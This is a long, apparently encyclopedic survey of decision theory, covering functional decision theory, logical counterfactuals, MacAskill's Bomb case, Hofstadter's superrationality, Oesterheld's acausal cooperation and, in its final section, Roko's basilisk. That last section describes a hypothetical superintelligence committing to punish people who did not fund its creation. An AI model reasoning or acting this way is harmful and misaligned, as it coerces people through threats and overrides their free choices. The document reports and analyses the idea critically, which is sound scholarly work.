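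Some of the defenders' cases don't rest on comparing how well different agents fare. "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Levinstein and Soares, uses one that Gibbard and Harper devised. Death meets a man in Damascus and tells him that he will come for him tomorrow. Death works from a book, written in advance, that lists where and when each person will die. The man can stay and have a peaceful evening or flee to Aleppo and spend the night exhausted on the road. A CDT agent can't settle on either, because the more likely it thinks it is to stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. An FDT agent supposes that the book matches whatever it outputs, so it expects to die in either city and stays for the peaceful evening. Causal theorists have replies to this, and Schwarz said he knew of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad answer. But someone who isn't swayed by one-boxers' greater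 winnings could still think that the FDT agent chooses better here.

### Supposing what is mathematically impossible

Even someone who likes FDT's verdicts may wonder how the agent reaches them. The agent has to ask what would happen if its decision function gave each of the available outputs. But a deterministic program with a fixed input has only one possible output, and the statement that it gives another is false in the way that a wrong sum is false. Yudkowsky and Soares used the example of 6288 + 1048, which is 7336 in every possible world. A CDT agent that is going to take two boxes can imagine taking one, since the world could have gone that way, but an FDT agent must imagine that mathematics is different. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a "counterpossible".

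Schwarz pointed out that ordinary logic copes badly with supposing a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians often do this, for example by supposing that there is a largest prime, and accept whatever they can derive, including a contradiction. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends taking one box, then supposing that it recommends taking two would let us conclude that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and any other claim, even an impossible one.

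The trouble is practical as well as philosophical. Soares and Fallenstein, who argued that agents embedded in their environment need counterpossibles, examined two ways to formalise them, one based on graphs and one on searching for proofs. Suppose a proof-searching agent can take $5 or $10, and it first finds a proof that taking the $5 would earn it $5 and taking the $10 would earn it nothing. It then takes the $5. The proof contains no mistake, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent has chosen the worse option because of a statement that its own choice makes true. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem.

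FDT also has a problem with probabilities. An FDT agent weighs outcomes by how likely they would be if its function gave a certain output. When the agent supposes an output that the function doesn't actually give, it presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. The agent then gives probability 1 to some statements and also to something incompatible with them, and Schwarz doubted that the result is a probability distribution at all. He also asked whether, when we suppose that FDT gives a different answer in one problem, we should hold its answers to all other problems fixed. If we don't, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of choosing another act in a different problem.

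This last question may be the most important. Suppose that a program takes one box if 6288 + 1048 is even and two boxes if it is odd. To imagine that it takes two boxes, should we imagine that the sum is 7337, that 7336 is odd, or only that the program's last step goes differently? Each option has different consequences for other programs that do arithmetic. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on a personal website, argues that logicians can already model reasoning from impossible premises, but that FDT doesn't specify what depends on what once the agent has imagined such a change.

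FDT's proponents admit most of this. A logical counterfactual is a statement of what would follow if a computation gave an output that it does not in fact give, and Yudkowsky and Soares called the lack of a satisfactory account of such statements the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT. Levinstein and Soares wrote in a draft that every formulation of FDT they knew of needs non-trivial logical counterfactuals, and they accept in the published paper that the theory needs a better account of them to succeed. They added that the classic decision problems can be discussed without such an account. That is reasonable for puzzles in which the predictor's forecast is stipulated to match the agent's output, but an agent outside such a puzzle has to work out for itself what matches its output.

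The most helpful reply comes from a causal theorist. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek noticed that "if my decision algorithm gave a different output" has two readings. "If the team's captain were left-handed" has two as well, since it could be about the person who is actually captain or about the team having a different, left-handed captain. An agent can similarly suppose that the algorithm it actually runs gives an impossible output, or that it runs a different algorithm, which is possible. Kocurek thought the second supposition was enough to make an FDT agent take only one box in Newcomb's problem, smoke in the smoking lesion case and stay in Damascus. It also suits human beings, who don't know which algorithm they run. Schwarz had made a similar suggestion when he asked why an FDT agent shouldn't simply suppose that it is the kind of agent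 who chooses a certain act.

This reading won't help an agent that knows its own source code and is certain that it would run that same code whatever the code's output. Kocurek accepted that an AI might be in this position, and Yudkowsky and Soares had AIs in mind from the start when they developed FDT. The reading may also lose some of the connections that make FDT distinctive. If the agent had run a different algorithm, a predictor who examined its head would have made a different forecast, but a stranger in a distant galaxy who happens to run the agent's actual algorithm would presumably have acted as before. Yudkowsky and Soares had seen a version of this problem. They argued that the agent must imagine everyone who predicts its actual algorithm predicting as if that algorithm behaved differently, which brings back the impossible supposition.

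Kocurek believed that even the impossible supposition can be handled. Philosophers have proposed several theories of counterpossibles, which are conditionals that begin with an impossible supposition. Some of these theories add impossible worlds to the possible ones, and others add mathematical facts to causal graphs. Kocurek's own approach treats an impossible supposition as a temporary change in what words mean. For example, one rule of probability is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A theorist stating this rule uses "not" in the ordinary sense, while an agent imagining a contradiction may use "not" in some other sense. If we keep the two senses apart, the agent's probabilities can still obey the rule. To judge a counterpossible, the agent tries out meanings that would make the first half true and checks whether the second half is then true as well.

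This answers Schwarz's worry about probability better than his worry about how far the change should spread. A word can be reinterpreted in a huge number of ways, and Kocurek acknowledged that the reasonable ones depend on context. FDT requires that the reasonable reinterpretations change the copy's choice and the predictor's forecast but not the gene or the coin. That may well be right, but so far the theory's defenders have assumed it without deriving it from the theory.

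Others would rather do without logical counterfactuals. A commenter on *$1000 USD prize circular dependency of counterfactuals* described two alternatives, that counterfactuals don't exist and that an agent's choice of policy should change what it expects its source code to be. In the discussion of *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals*, one participant held that logical counterfactuals make sense only for a reasoner with limited resources, who can't yet work out which answer is necessarily true. An agent that is still deliberating is in this position because it doesn't know its output, just as most people don't know whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. It can therefore consider each possibility without contradicting anything it has established. But an agent that treats its output as an unknown fact to learn about comes close to following EDT, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

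CDT also has trouble with supposition. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, explained that if the laws of nature are deterministic, someone could have acted differently only if the laws or the initial state of the universe had been different. Standard theories of counterfactuals must accept one or the other, and either is awkward for CDT, which holds fixed everything outside the agent's causal influence. Gallow offered an account that avoids the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares made a stronger objection, that a CDT agent imagines something impossible when it imagines its act changing while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz denied this because in the situation causal theorists imagine, the decision function also outputs the other act. So neither side has a complete theory of supposition, but the causal theorist at least starts from a possible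 situation.

### When two systems run the same computation

An FDT agent also has to know which things in the world depend on its decision function. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in a 2019 forum post, "A Critique of Functional Decision Theory", that there may be no fact about this. He imagined two calculators, an ordinary one and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. Asked for 6288 + 1048, the foreign calculator displays −7336. The same physical machine could be computing either of two functions, depending on what people in that country use the sign to mean. If they use it to mean that a number is positive, both calculators are adding. If they use it as we do, the foreign calculator is adding and then changing the sign.

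This example is less damaging than it looks. An FDT agent wants to know what each calculator would display if the sum were different. If the sum were 7337, the foreign calculator would display −7337, whatever its makers meant by the sign. The agent can therefore draw an arrow from the sum to both displays without deciding whether the two machines compute the same function.

A harder problem comes from the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam argued that with enough ingenuity one can match the successive states of almost any physical object, even a rock, to the steps of almost any computation. If every such match counted, an FDT agent would have copies everywhere and would have to take them all into account. So there must be some limit on which matches count. This difficulty isn't unique to FDT, since anyone who says that a laptop is running a spreadsheet relies on the same limit. But a rough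 limit is good enough for that purpose, whereas in FDT the choice of limit can determine whether an agent should give up $1,000.

Near-copies are the more common difficulty. Levinstein and Soares acknowledged that a full version of FDT needs a theory of how similar two algorithms have to be, as well as a theory of logical counterfactuals. MacAskill showed what can go wrong without one by starting with a lesion and gradually turning it into a predictor:

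1. A lesion affects how people reason, so that those who have it tend to take one box. By some blind physical process, it also causes money to appear in the opaque box. An FDT agent takes both boxes, because nothing here depends on its decision function.
2. The lesion no longer produces the money directly. Somebody looks for the lesion and puts the money in if they find it. The correlation is exactly as strong as before, but now there is a person making a prediction, and FDT's defenders would presumably want the agent to take one box.
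3. The person studies more and more of the agent's brain, and ends up running a complete simulation of it. An FDT agent clearly takes one box.

MacAskill found it arbitrary that routing the same influence through a predictor should make such a difference. The series also has no obvious point at which a medical test becomes a model of somebody's reasoning. Neal's feasible predictor belongs somewhere in the middle. If it forecasts a student's choice from what earlier students did, its forecast depends on her decision function only if theirs were close enough to hers, and nobody has said how close they must be.

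*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) accepts that FDT may be under-defined but argues that well-defined variants can serve the same purpose. In its "pragmatic" version, the agent weighs how likely it is that two processes compute the same function. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's boxes assigns probability s to the forecast coming from a process that computes the agent's decision function without error, and otherwise assumes that the forecast is unrelated to its choice. Taking one box gains an expected 1,000,000s dollars and costs $1,000, so it is better whenever s is above 0.001. In MacAskill's series, s would rise gradually from zero instead of jumping suddenly, and the agent would change its choice when s passed 0.001, just as people switch at a definite point in any decision under uncertainty.

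Weighing by probability works well when the agent doesn't know some fact, such as whether the predictor used a simulation or a questionnaire. It is harder to make sense of when the agent knows every physical detail and still can't say whether two processes match, because it isn't clear what the probability would measure. One could use degrees of similarity instead, but the agent would then need to know how much weight to give a partial match.

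Dai's 2023 post "UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever" lists a related open problem, which is how people are supposed to reason about the way their decisions relate to those of others. UDT is written for a program that can read its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols. How its output relates to another program's is then a well-defined mathematical question, but people have no such access to themselves.

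### Choosing a loss that the agent can see

In MacAskill's best-known case, the predictor's computation clearly matches the agent's, because the predictor simulated the agent. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100. The predictor, now long dead, used its simulation to predict which box the agent would take. It put the bomb in Left if it predicted Right, and nothing there if it predicted Left. It makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying that it predicted Right. In the version in *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, the agent is also the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so its choice can't affect its reputation.

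CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent works out what its output on seeing the bomb would lead to:

- Right: it pays $100.
- Left: with a probability of 1 in 10²⁴, the predictor is wrong and the agent dies. Otherwise there is no bomb, and it pays nothing.

If the agent values its life at $10 million, the expected cost of Left is 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. Right would be the better output only if the agent valued its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. The agent therefore takes Left to save $100, even though it can see the bomb and will burn to death.

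MacAskill concluded that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his name for the seemingly obvious principle that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the one with the highest payoff. A defender quoted in *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* objected that the principle rules out a wide class of desirable behaviour. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, paying after reaching the city is a certain loss, so anyone who thinks it is rational to pay, and not merely decent, must reject Guaranteed Payoffs.

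The defenders' main reply is that the policy of taking Left wins in nearly all possible runs. If a trillion trillion agents would all take Left even if they saw a bomb, then on average one of them finds a bomb and dies, and each of the others saves $100. Defenders say that considering only the agent who dies means judging the policy by its single failure. A commenter named artifax similarly argued under Schwarz's post that the situations in which FDT agents do worse are less likely than those in which they do better.

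Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thought it was better to judge a theory by whether it gives good results across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them, but admitted that he couldn't prove this. The reply about averages seems weaker in Bomb than it did for the hitchhiker, who has at least been rescued. An agent looking at the bomb knows that the policy has failed in its own case, and that the savings go to agents who don't exist or are somewhere else.

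But the agent might not know this if, as in counterfactual mugging, it could be part of the predictor's simulation. Among agents who would take Left, the real ones almost never see a bomb, while simulated ones always do. Such an agent who sees a bomb should think it is almost certainly in the simulation, where taking Left burns nobody and keeps the bomb out of the real agent's box. A LessWrong user called dxu defended FDT's answer to blackmail in similar terms, arguing that someone who refuses to pay is very likely only a counterfactual version of themselves. Schwarz wasn't persuaded and said he was sure he was the real version. He may be wrong to be sure if a predictor has run a conscious simulation of him. As with the coin, though, the reply fails if the predictor used a cruder method.

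In practice, an FDT agent would almost certainly pay the $100, because no real person could be sure that a predictor is wrong only once in 10²⁴ cases. Suppose the agent assigns some small probability to the story being false and the bomb being there whatever it decides. If it values its life at $10 million, choosing Right is better once this probability is above 1 in 100,000. But MacAskill was objecting to the theory's principle. If the agent ought to pay even when it has no doubts about the story, then the principle is wrong, even if doubt would lead a real agent to pay.

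Schwarz's own cases have less extreme odds. In one, a person can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer, but FDT recommends refusing. He called that advice insane, but conceded that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises. He thought his other case, "Procreation", was worse for FDT because an agent who follows FDT doesn't even gain on average.

A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Suppose he values a good life at 100, a miserable one at 40 and never existing at 0. An FDT agent with these values has children if it thinks the chance that its father's choice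 would have matched its own is above 60 percent. A CDT agent in the same position treats its existence as settled, has no children and has a good life.

Heighn, a pseudonymous defender of FDT, called the comparison unfair. According to *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, he argued that the story punishes FDT agents directly, because the father follows FDT whatever theory his son follows. If each father followed the same theory as his son, CDT fathers would tend to remain childless, so few CDT sons would exist. This change makes the comparison even only if people who never existed count as having done badly. It also doesn't affect Schwarz's original story, a situation that someone could in principle face. artifax objected that the story leads to a regress, because the father must have had the same reason to worry about the grandfather, and so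 on back to an ancestor who had no reason to have children. Schwarz answered that the story is possible because he had never assumed that every father's choice matched his son's with certainty.

In all these cases, an agent gives something up for the sake of situations other than the one it is in. Dai came to see this as a serious problem for UDT. Most people seem to have what philosophers call indexical values, meaning that they care more about themselves here and now than about other versions of themselves that might have existed. A UDT agent has one fixed set of preferences over complete histories of the world, so its values can't shift to favour whichever branch it turns out to be in. Dai had no solution for agents whose values do shift. Going back to CDT wouldn't help, because a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would have a reason to stop using CDT. In his 2023 post, he said he was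 no longer sure UDT was on the right track.

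## How one person's choice can be linked to the choices of others

An exact copy has to choose as its original does. Ordinary people have no copies, and nobody simulates them before they decide whether to vote or return a lost wallet. If one person's choice has any bearing on a stranger's, it is because the two think alike to some degree. Choices are called linked when they tend to match because similar reasoning produces them. How closely ordinary people's choices are linked is a factual question, but the stakes determine how close the link must be before it should change what someone does.

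### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter, a columnist for *Scientific American*, sent twenty friends and colleagues a letter describing a group version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each had to answer C for "cooperate" or D for "defect" without consulting the others. Oesterheld simplified the payoffs in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Answering C adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19 players, and answering D adds $5 to the player's own. Everyone gets $38 if all answer C and $5 if all answer D. A lone defector gets $43 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A player always gets $5 more by answering D than by answering C, whatever the others do.

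Hofstadter thought they should all answer C. If the problem has one rational answer and all the players are rational, they will all find it, so a player can ignore the mixed outcomes and compare $38 with $5. He called this reasoning "superrationality". He compared it to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it, and who all get 39 if they do it properly.

A causal theorist can accept all of this and still say the one rational answer is D. Oesterheld preferred to argue from similarity, which comes in degrees. Suppose each other player is more likely to cooperate if this player does, and call the difference in probability d. Cooperating then gains an expected 19 × $2 × d, or $38d, and costs $5, so it is worthwhile if d is above about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 other players, d would only need to be above a quarter of a percentage point.

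Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated. He complained that those who cooperated mostly did so "for the wrong reasons". The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

Scott Buresh, who defected, came closer to superrationality than any of the others. He assumed that everyone went through the same mental process as he did, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. But he treated that number as fixed, calculated that defecting would pay him about three times as much, and defected. When he heard that most of the others had done the same, he was furious with them.

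Later experiments are harder to interpret. Oesterheld cited a prisoner's dilemma study by Shafir and Tversky, in which 97 percent of players defected after learning that the other player had defected, and 84 percent after learning that the other had cooperated. When they didn't know, only 63 percent defected. This fits people treating their own choice as a sign of what the other player will do, since it stops being a sign once they know. Kindness explains the result less well, because a kind person would presumably want to return a favour. The usual explanation is that people are reasoning badly. Oesterheld leaned towards thinking that most people have no strong intuition in daily life that their own choices are signs of what others will do.

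### Drescher on everyday decency

In his 2006 book *Good and Real*, Gary Drescher argued that ordinary people already allow for acausal links in how they behave, although they have no explicit theory of them. He called superrationality "subjunctive reciprocity". It means that I help you because if people who reason as I do refused to help in such cases, I would go without help when I needed it. In ordinary reciprocity, my reason is that you may help me later.

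Suppose someone finds a stranger's wallet and could keep the cash without anyone knowing. The owner will never be able to repay her for returning it. But if she keeps it, she has reason to expect that people who think like her will keep her wallet when she loses it. She might try to adopt the rule "everyone returns wallets except me", but others who reason as she does would each make the same exception for themselves. Oesterheld gave the example of a player called Dennis, who decides that the rational policy is to cooperate unless one's name is Dennis. Players with other names have no reason to adopt his exception.

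Drescher also thought people waver because someone who behaves decently without knowing why can easily be persuaded that their own act makes no difference to what anyone else does. This could be why some people who have thought hard about the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting.

Drescher hoped to base morality on this kind of reasoning. Oesterheld objected that such reasoning only shows people how to pursue goals they already have. An egoist in sixteenth-century Spain had good reason to behave like a devout Catholic, but that didn't make Catholic morality true or the egoist devout. A morality based on subjunctive reciprocity would also leave out many who matter morally. Babies and animals don't reason about linked choices, and most philosophers who would take both of Newcomb's boxes reject such reasoning, but it is still wrong to be cruel to any of them.

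Oesterheld doubted that superrationality explains much decent behaviour. People usually deal with one another repeatedly and care about their reputations, and the strategies that do well in repeated games tend to start by cooperating. He also argued that evolution would have made people superrational if superrationality had been very useful, since relatives are rough copies of one another and our ancestors often faced similar dilemmas. This second argument seems weaker because, as he pointed out, evolution could have built in cooperation among similar creatures without making them reason about how their choices are linked.

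### From the whiteboard to looser likenesses

In the interview *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began with an exact copy before moving to less exact cases. He imagined a selfish, deterministic AI system and its perfect copy on spaceships flying in opposite directions, both receiving exactly the same inputs. Each can press one button to take $1,000 for itself or a second button to send $1 million to its counterpart. Each also has a whiteboard. If the AI wants its copy to draw a kitten, it can draw one itself, and the same kitten will appear on the copy's whiteboard light-years away. Carlsmith called this a weird form of control, and thought that the AI should press the button it wants its copy to press.

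If the copying is slightly imperfect, or if one AI wears a blue hat and the other a red one, their doodles might soon look quite different, because almost anything can influence a doodle. But they would probably still press the same button, since neither has a reason to let a hat affect a decision about a million dollars. Two agents can therefore differ in most of what they do and still be closely linked in one decision, if both decide for the same reasons. With these stakes, even a very weak link can be enough, because sending the money is worthwhile if it makes the other AI just over 0.1 percentage points more likely to send its own.

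Carlsmith also applied this idea to a case very different from the spaceships. Someone reading about prison camps in the First World War might hope that the guards were as kind as the evidence allows. The reader and the guards are all human, with similar genes and perhaps similar ways of making decisions. If the reader's kindness today is even weak evidence of the guards' kindness, the reader may have a reason to be kinder. Carlsmith left open how strong such correlations are, and advised against doing things that look stupid by normal standards. Wiblin and colleagues wrote that trying to improve the past is "nuts by anyone's lights", including Carlsmith's. But the argument has no obvious stopping point, because similarity between people decreases gradually. One can only weigh the strength of the link against the drawbacks of acting on it.

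### Cooperation across a very large universe

Oesterheld thought that links between people on Earth are usually too weak to matter, and that the case for taking them seriously depends on there being vastly more people elsewhere. His argument has five premises:

1. The universe, or a collection of universes, is so large that it contains an enormous number of intelligent beings we can never affect or hear from.
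2. Some decision theory that counts acausal links is correct. It doesn't matter much which one.
3. Some of those beings think about such decisions as we do, but want different things.
4. Some of them care about what happens in places they will never see, including here.
5. We can find out roughly what they want, and can sometimes provide it cheaply.

He imagined someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. This person can either reduce suffering by one more unit or produce 100 units of what other beings value, such as art and science. Far away, an art lover lives where there is plenty of art and a great deal of suffering, which she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each does better by helping with what the other cares about.

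Oesterheld worked out a simple case in which n agents with different goals always choose alike. Each can produce either an amount A of what it values or an amount B of what each of k randomly chosen agents values. Each agent gets A if they all pursue their own goals, and can expect n × (k/n) × B = kB if they all help others. When k is 1, helping is better if B is greater than A. An agent should therefore give a stranger's goals the same weight as its own.

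The size of the universe makes no difference to this result, because n cancels out. It matters when the links are weak. Suppose that m agents hold each set of goals, that each helper helps one other set, and that an agent's choice to help makes every other agent more likely to help by d. Helping costs the agent A directly. It can also expect dm more helpers for its goals, each contributing B, and dm fewer agents pursuing those goals for themselves, each of whom would have contributed A. Helping is better if:

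d × m × (B − A) > A

With A = 1, B = 2 and d = 0.01, m must be above 100. If a million agents share each set of goals, the expected gain is 10,000 and the cost is 1. A weak link that can be ignored in a small group could therefore matter in a universe with a huge number of agents.

The calculation assumes that an agent is linked as strongly to beings with different goals as to those who share its own. Critics suspect that we are linked only to near-copies of ourselves, who want what we want and don't need our help. Oesterheld replied that agents with almost any values can use the same decision theory. This shows that links between beings with different goals are possible, but not that they are as strong. If the link with like-minded agents were ten times stronger, helping others would be worthwhile only where it was more than ten times as efficient as pursuing one's own goals.

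Oesterheld recommended cooperating more with the people around us and encouraging others to do so. He also recommended moral pluralism, meaning giving weight to many values instead of one, though this went against his own inclinations as a self-described utilitarian for the most part. He thought a compromise among countless civilisations would include many values, and that a single-minded civilisation would miss much of the benefit. He favoured moral reflection because many beings would presumably prefer that others act on carefully considered values, but he saw a difficulty in that people often support reflection because they expect their own side to win. He thought we know too little about distant values to say what they imply about abortion or the death penalty.

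Oesterheld's most important recommendation may be to make sure that our successors also cooperate with distant beings. They will probably be better than we are at working out what those beings want, and will be far more able to provide it. He was especially concerned that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. He thought it safer to let an AI work out the compromise for itself than to build one in, because we might get it wrong. The AI might also discover that no such beings exist, and could then stop making sacrifices for them.

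His advice affects the far future because spreading an idea or designing an AI influences later generations on Earth in the ordinary causal way. The acausal link is to beings elsewhere who face similar decisions, and it gives us an extra reason to care how those later generations behave. His argument doesn't require anyone in the future to predict or reward what we do now, whereas acausal trade with a superintelligence, which the next section covers, does depend on prediction.

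### A thousand linked voters

If linking a choice to 1,000 others multiplies its benefits, it also multiplies its downsides, so the choice doesn't necessarily matter 1,000 times as much.

Suppose a ballot measure would be worth $500 to each of 1,000 supporters and nothing to anyone else. Voting costs each supporter $10 in time and travel, and each extra vote raises the measure's chance of passing by 1 in 10,000. The table compares a supporter who decides independently with one whose choice all the others will match.

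| | Decides independently | Linked to the other 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only their own gains and costs | Gains $0.05, costs $10: stays home | Gains $50, costs $10: votes |
| Counts everyone's equally | Gains $50, costs $10: votes | Gains $50,000, costs $10,000: votes |

The link changes the decision of the self-interested supporter, who receives a share of the benefit from all 1,000 votes but pays for only one. It doesn't change the impartial supporter's decision, because the benefits are five times the costs with or without it. If voting cost $60, all four would stay home. In this example, a perfect link leads a self-interested person to do what an impartial person would do without it.

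A partial link may not be enough to make voting worthwhile for the self-interested supporter. If voting makes each of the other 999 more likely to vote by d, this supporter can expect to gain $0.05 × (1 + 999d). Since voting costs $10, they should vote only if d is above about 20 percentage points. The impartial supporter multiplies both benefits and costs by (1 + 999d), so d doesn't affect whether they should vote.

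A link between choices can change an impartial person's decision when the effects of many acts don't just add up. If the measure passes only when at least 900 supporters vote, and 300 are expected, one more vote achieves nothing, but a thousand matching votes would cost $10,000 and secure $500,000. When the effects do add up, having many counterparts gives no new reason to act to someone who already cares equally about everyone. Oesterheld's argument avoids this problem because his agents have different goals and don't already count one another's gains as their own.

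### Noise and self-knowledge

People's choices depend on sleep, mood and what they happened to read that morning. Suppose two people share a way of reasoning that is equally likely to favour cooperating or defecting. Each follows it with probability r, and otherwise acts on a whim, cooperating half the time. An outside observer who sees one of them cooperate would put the other's chance of cooperating r² higher than if the first had defected. If r is one half, the difference is 25 percentage points.

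Noise weakens the link between two people's choices but does not remove it. The link is stronger for someone who knows they are following the shared reasoning, because only the other person's noise matters. The difference is then r, or 50 points in this example.

A more serious problem is that few people use any shared theory to make such choices. If only one in twenty of the other players in Hofstadter's game uses this reasoning, and they follow it half the time, d falls to 2.5 points. That is far below the 13 points needed with 19 other players, and would be enough only with more than 100.

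The tickle defence, which explained why an EDT agent might smoke, raises a different doubt. Suppose a voter notices that she is keen to vote. Her keenness may be good evidence that other supporters are keen too, but once she has taken it into account, she may learn nothing more about them by voting. If so, the link between her choice and theirs gives an EDT agent no reason to vote. Buresh reasoned similarly when he used his own inclination to predict how many others would cooperate and then defected.

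One reply, as in the smoking case, is that people don't know their own motives that well. Another is that the voter can't observe the conclusion of her reasoning until she reaches it. If other people are working through the same considerations, her conclusion may give her information that her mood did not. And Oesterheld noted that under TDT, links between similar reasoners matter, but a link like the one between a gene and smoking does not.

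This protects TDT from the tickle defence, but it also means that a TDT agent can count less of the correlation between people's choices. Supporters of the same party may all stay home because it is raining, or all turn out because they saw the same advertisement. Their choices would then match closely, but not because of shared reasoning. A TDT agent would have to ignore this part of the correlation, and nobody has a good way to measure the rest.

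### Do enough people reason this way?

Someone who cooperates *because* of an acausal link learns little about what people who have never heard of such links will do. Oesterheld stated the general rule that doing something only for a certain reason is no evidence about people who don't care about that reason. In his example, cooperating for superrational reasons would be pointless in a game against 19 people known to make fun of superrationality. If a student of decision theory votes to raise turnout acausally, she can expect at most a higher turnout among students of decision theory.

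Drescher's view offers a partial reply. If ordinary decency already contains a rough version of the same reasoning, the student's choice may be linked to the choices of many people who couldn't explain that reasoning. Whether it does is an empirical question that the experiments don't settle.

Oesterheld's main reply is that the group of linked agents can be large enough even if it is a tiny minority. Suppose 99.99 percent of agents have no link with us, but a billion others do, and our cooperating makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate. We can then expect 10 million more cooperators. It doesn't matter that many others benefit without contributing. On Earth, with about eight billion people, the same proportions would give 800,000 linked people and only 8,000 more cooperators, and a self-interested person would be unlikely ever to meet one of them.

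If our links with different agents are largely independent, we can be fairly confident of being linked to some of them, even if a link with any particular agent is unlikely. Oesterheld made this point in response to the worry that relying on such links is a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. The example was a box of a million balls, from which each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. A blue ball is unlikely on any one draw, but the box almost certainly contains plenty of them. The comparison fails if the uncertainty is about something that affects every link, such as whether acausal links should count at all, because then either all the links matter or none do.

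A person's own choice also tells them more about other people's choices when they know little about those people already. In another of Oesterheld's stories, a postal worker who is excellent at predicting the game tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice is then almost no evidence about the others, and the reason to cooperate disappears. People on Earth are often in this position because they have opinion polls and long experience of how others behave, but we have no comparable knowledge of distant civilisations. Oesterheld thought a player should decide as if committing to a policy before hearing the prediction, but this would persuade only someone who already accepts updateless reasoning.

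Defenders of Oesterheld's view have also answered the objection that nobody knows what counts as "the same choice" for beings in very different circumstances. The players in Hofstadter's game had two options, while a distant civilisation may have options that we can't imagine. The defenders suggest a general commitment to benefit the combined values of everyone who makes the same commitment, which agents could adopt whatever their options were. They concede that uncertainty about what to do makes cooperating less valuable, but don't think it removes all the value. Their suggestion suits a civilisation deciding what to build into its AIs, but is much less helpful to the person with the wallet, who is unlikely to have made such a commitment and would still have to work out whether it included returning the cash.

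## The argument that a future superintelligence responds to choices made now

The links between the players in Hofstadter's game depend on how alike they think. A superintelligence would probably think very differently from someone deciding whether to return a lost wallet, but it might be able to work out what she would do, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem. If it treated her better or worse because of the answer, she would have a reason to take it into account. The argument has four premises:

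1. An agent should choose as if setting the output of its own decision computation.
2. A future superintelligence will run that computation or closely predict its output.
3. It will act on the result.
4. Its response matters enough to outweigh the ordinary cost of the choice.

Together they imply that a person should make a costly choice if:

q × d × V > c

Here q is the chance that such an agent will exist and model the person. d is the chance that the model makes the sacrifice if the person does, minus the chance that it does so if the person doesn't. V is the value of the superintelligence's response, and c is the value of what the person gives up by making the sacrifice.

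Suppose the wallet holds $100, q is 1 in 1,000, and the finder's choice shifts the probability of the model's choice by 10 percentage points. The argument then gives her enough reason to return the wallet only if the response is worth more than $1 million to her. Any positive q and d satisfy the inequality if V is large enough. But the left side is zero if her choice makes no difference to the model or if the superintelligence ignores what the model shows.

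Part of this argument also works under CDT. If the finder's act leaves a record, and a superintelligence reads it and rewards her, her act has caused the reward, so a CDT agent would count it too. TDT also lets the finder count a model that somebody built without any record of her act, and it may give the superintelligence a reason to reward or punish acts that are already in the past.

### Roko's post

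On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He was writing for people who gave money to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In the post's central passage, quoted in RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, he raised the "ominous possibility" that a benevolent superintelligence might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about these risks but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. After it arrived, life might be pleasant for people who had ignored the problem and "a living hell" for the less generous half of those who had tried to help. He thought someone who gave more in order to escape punishment would be an even more likely target.

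The superintelligence he had in mind would carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for a hypothetical procedure that pursues human goals while allowing for moral progress. Even such an agent might have a reason to punish people. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that could save them would want to exist as soon as possible. It might arrive sooner if the fear of punishment made donors give more.

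The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains the reasoning with two agents, Alice and Bob, who lives after her. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows his exact source code, so she knows this before he exists. If she is certain that he will exist one day, it seems she must leave the money. If Bob followed CDT, he couldn't put her in this position, because she would see in his code that he wouldn't waste resources responding to a decision already made. If he followed TDT or UDT, he could recognise that Alice has, in effect, a copy of his code in her head, so his actions and her expectations are linked.

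Roko's argument therefore assumes that people today can play Alice's part. He thought the superintelligence would especially target people who had considered the argument, because they had a better chance of simulating the superintelligence in their heads. If a donor dies before the superintelligence exists, it could punish only a simulation of the donor. As RationalWiki's article points out, this threatens a selfish person only if they regard the simulation as themselves. For anyone who doesn't, V is zero unless they care about the simulation for its own sake.

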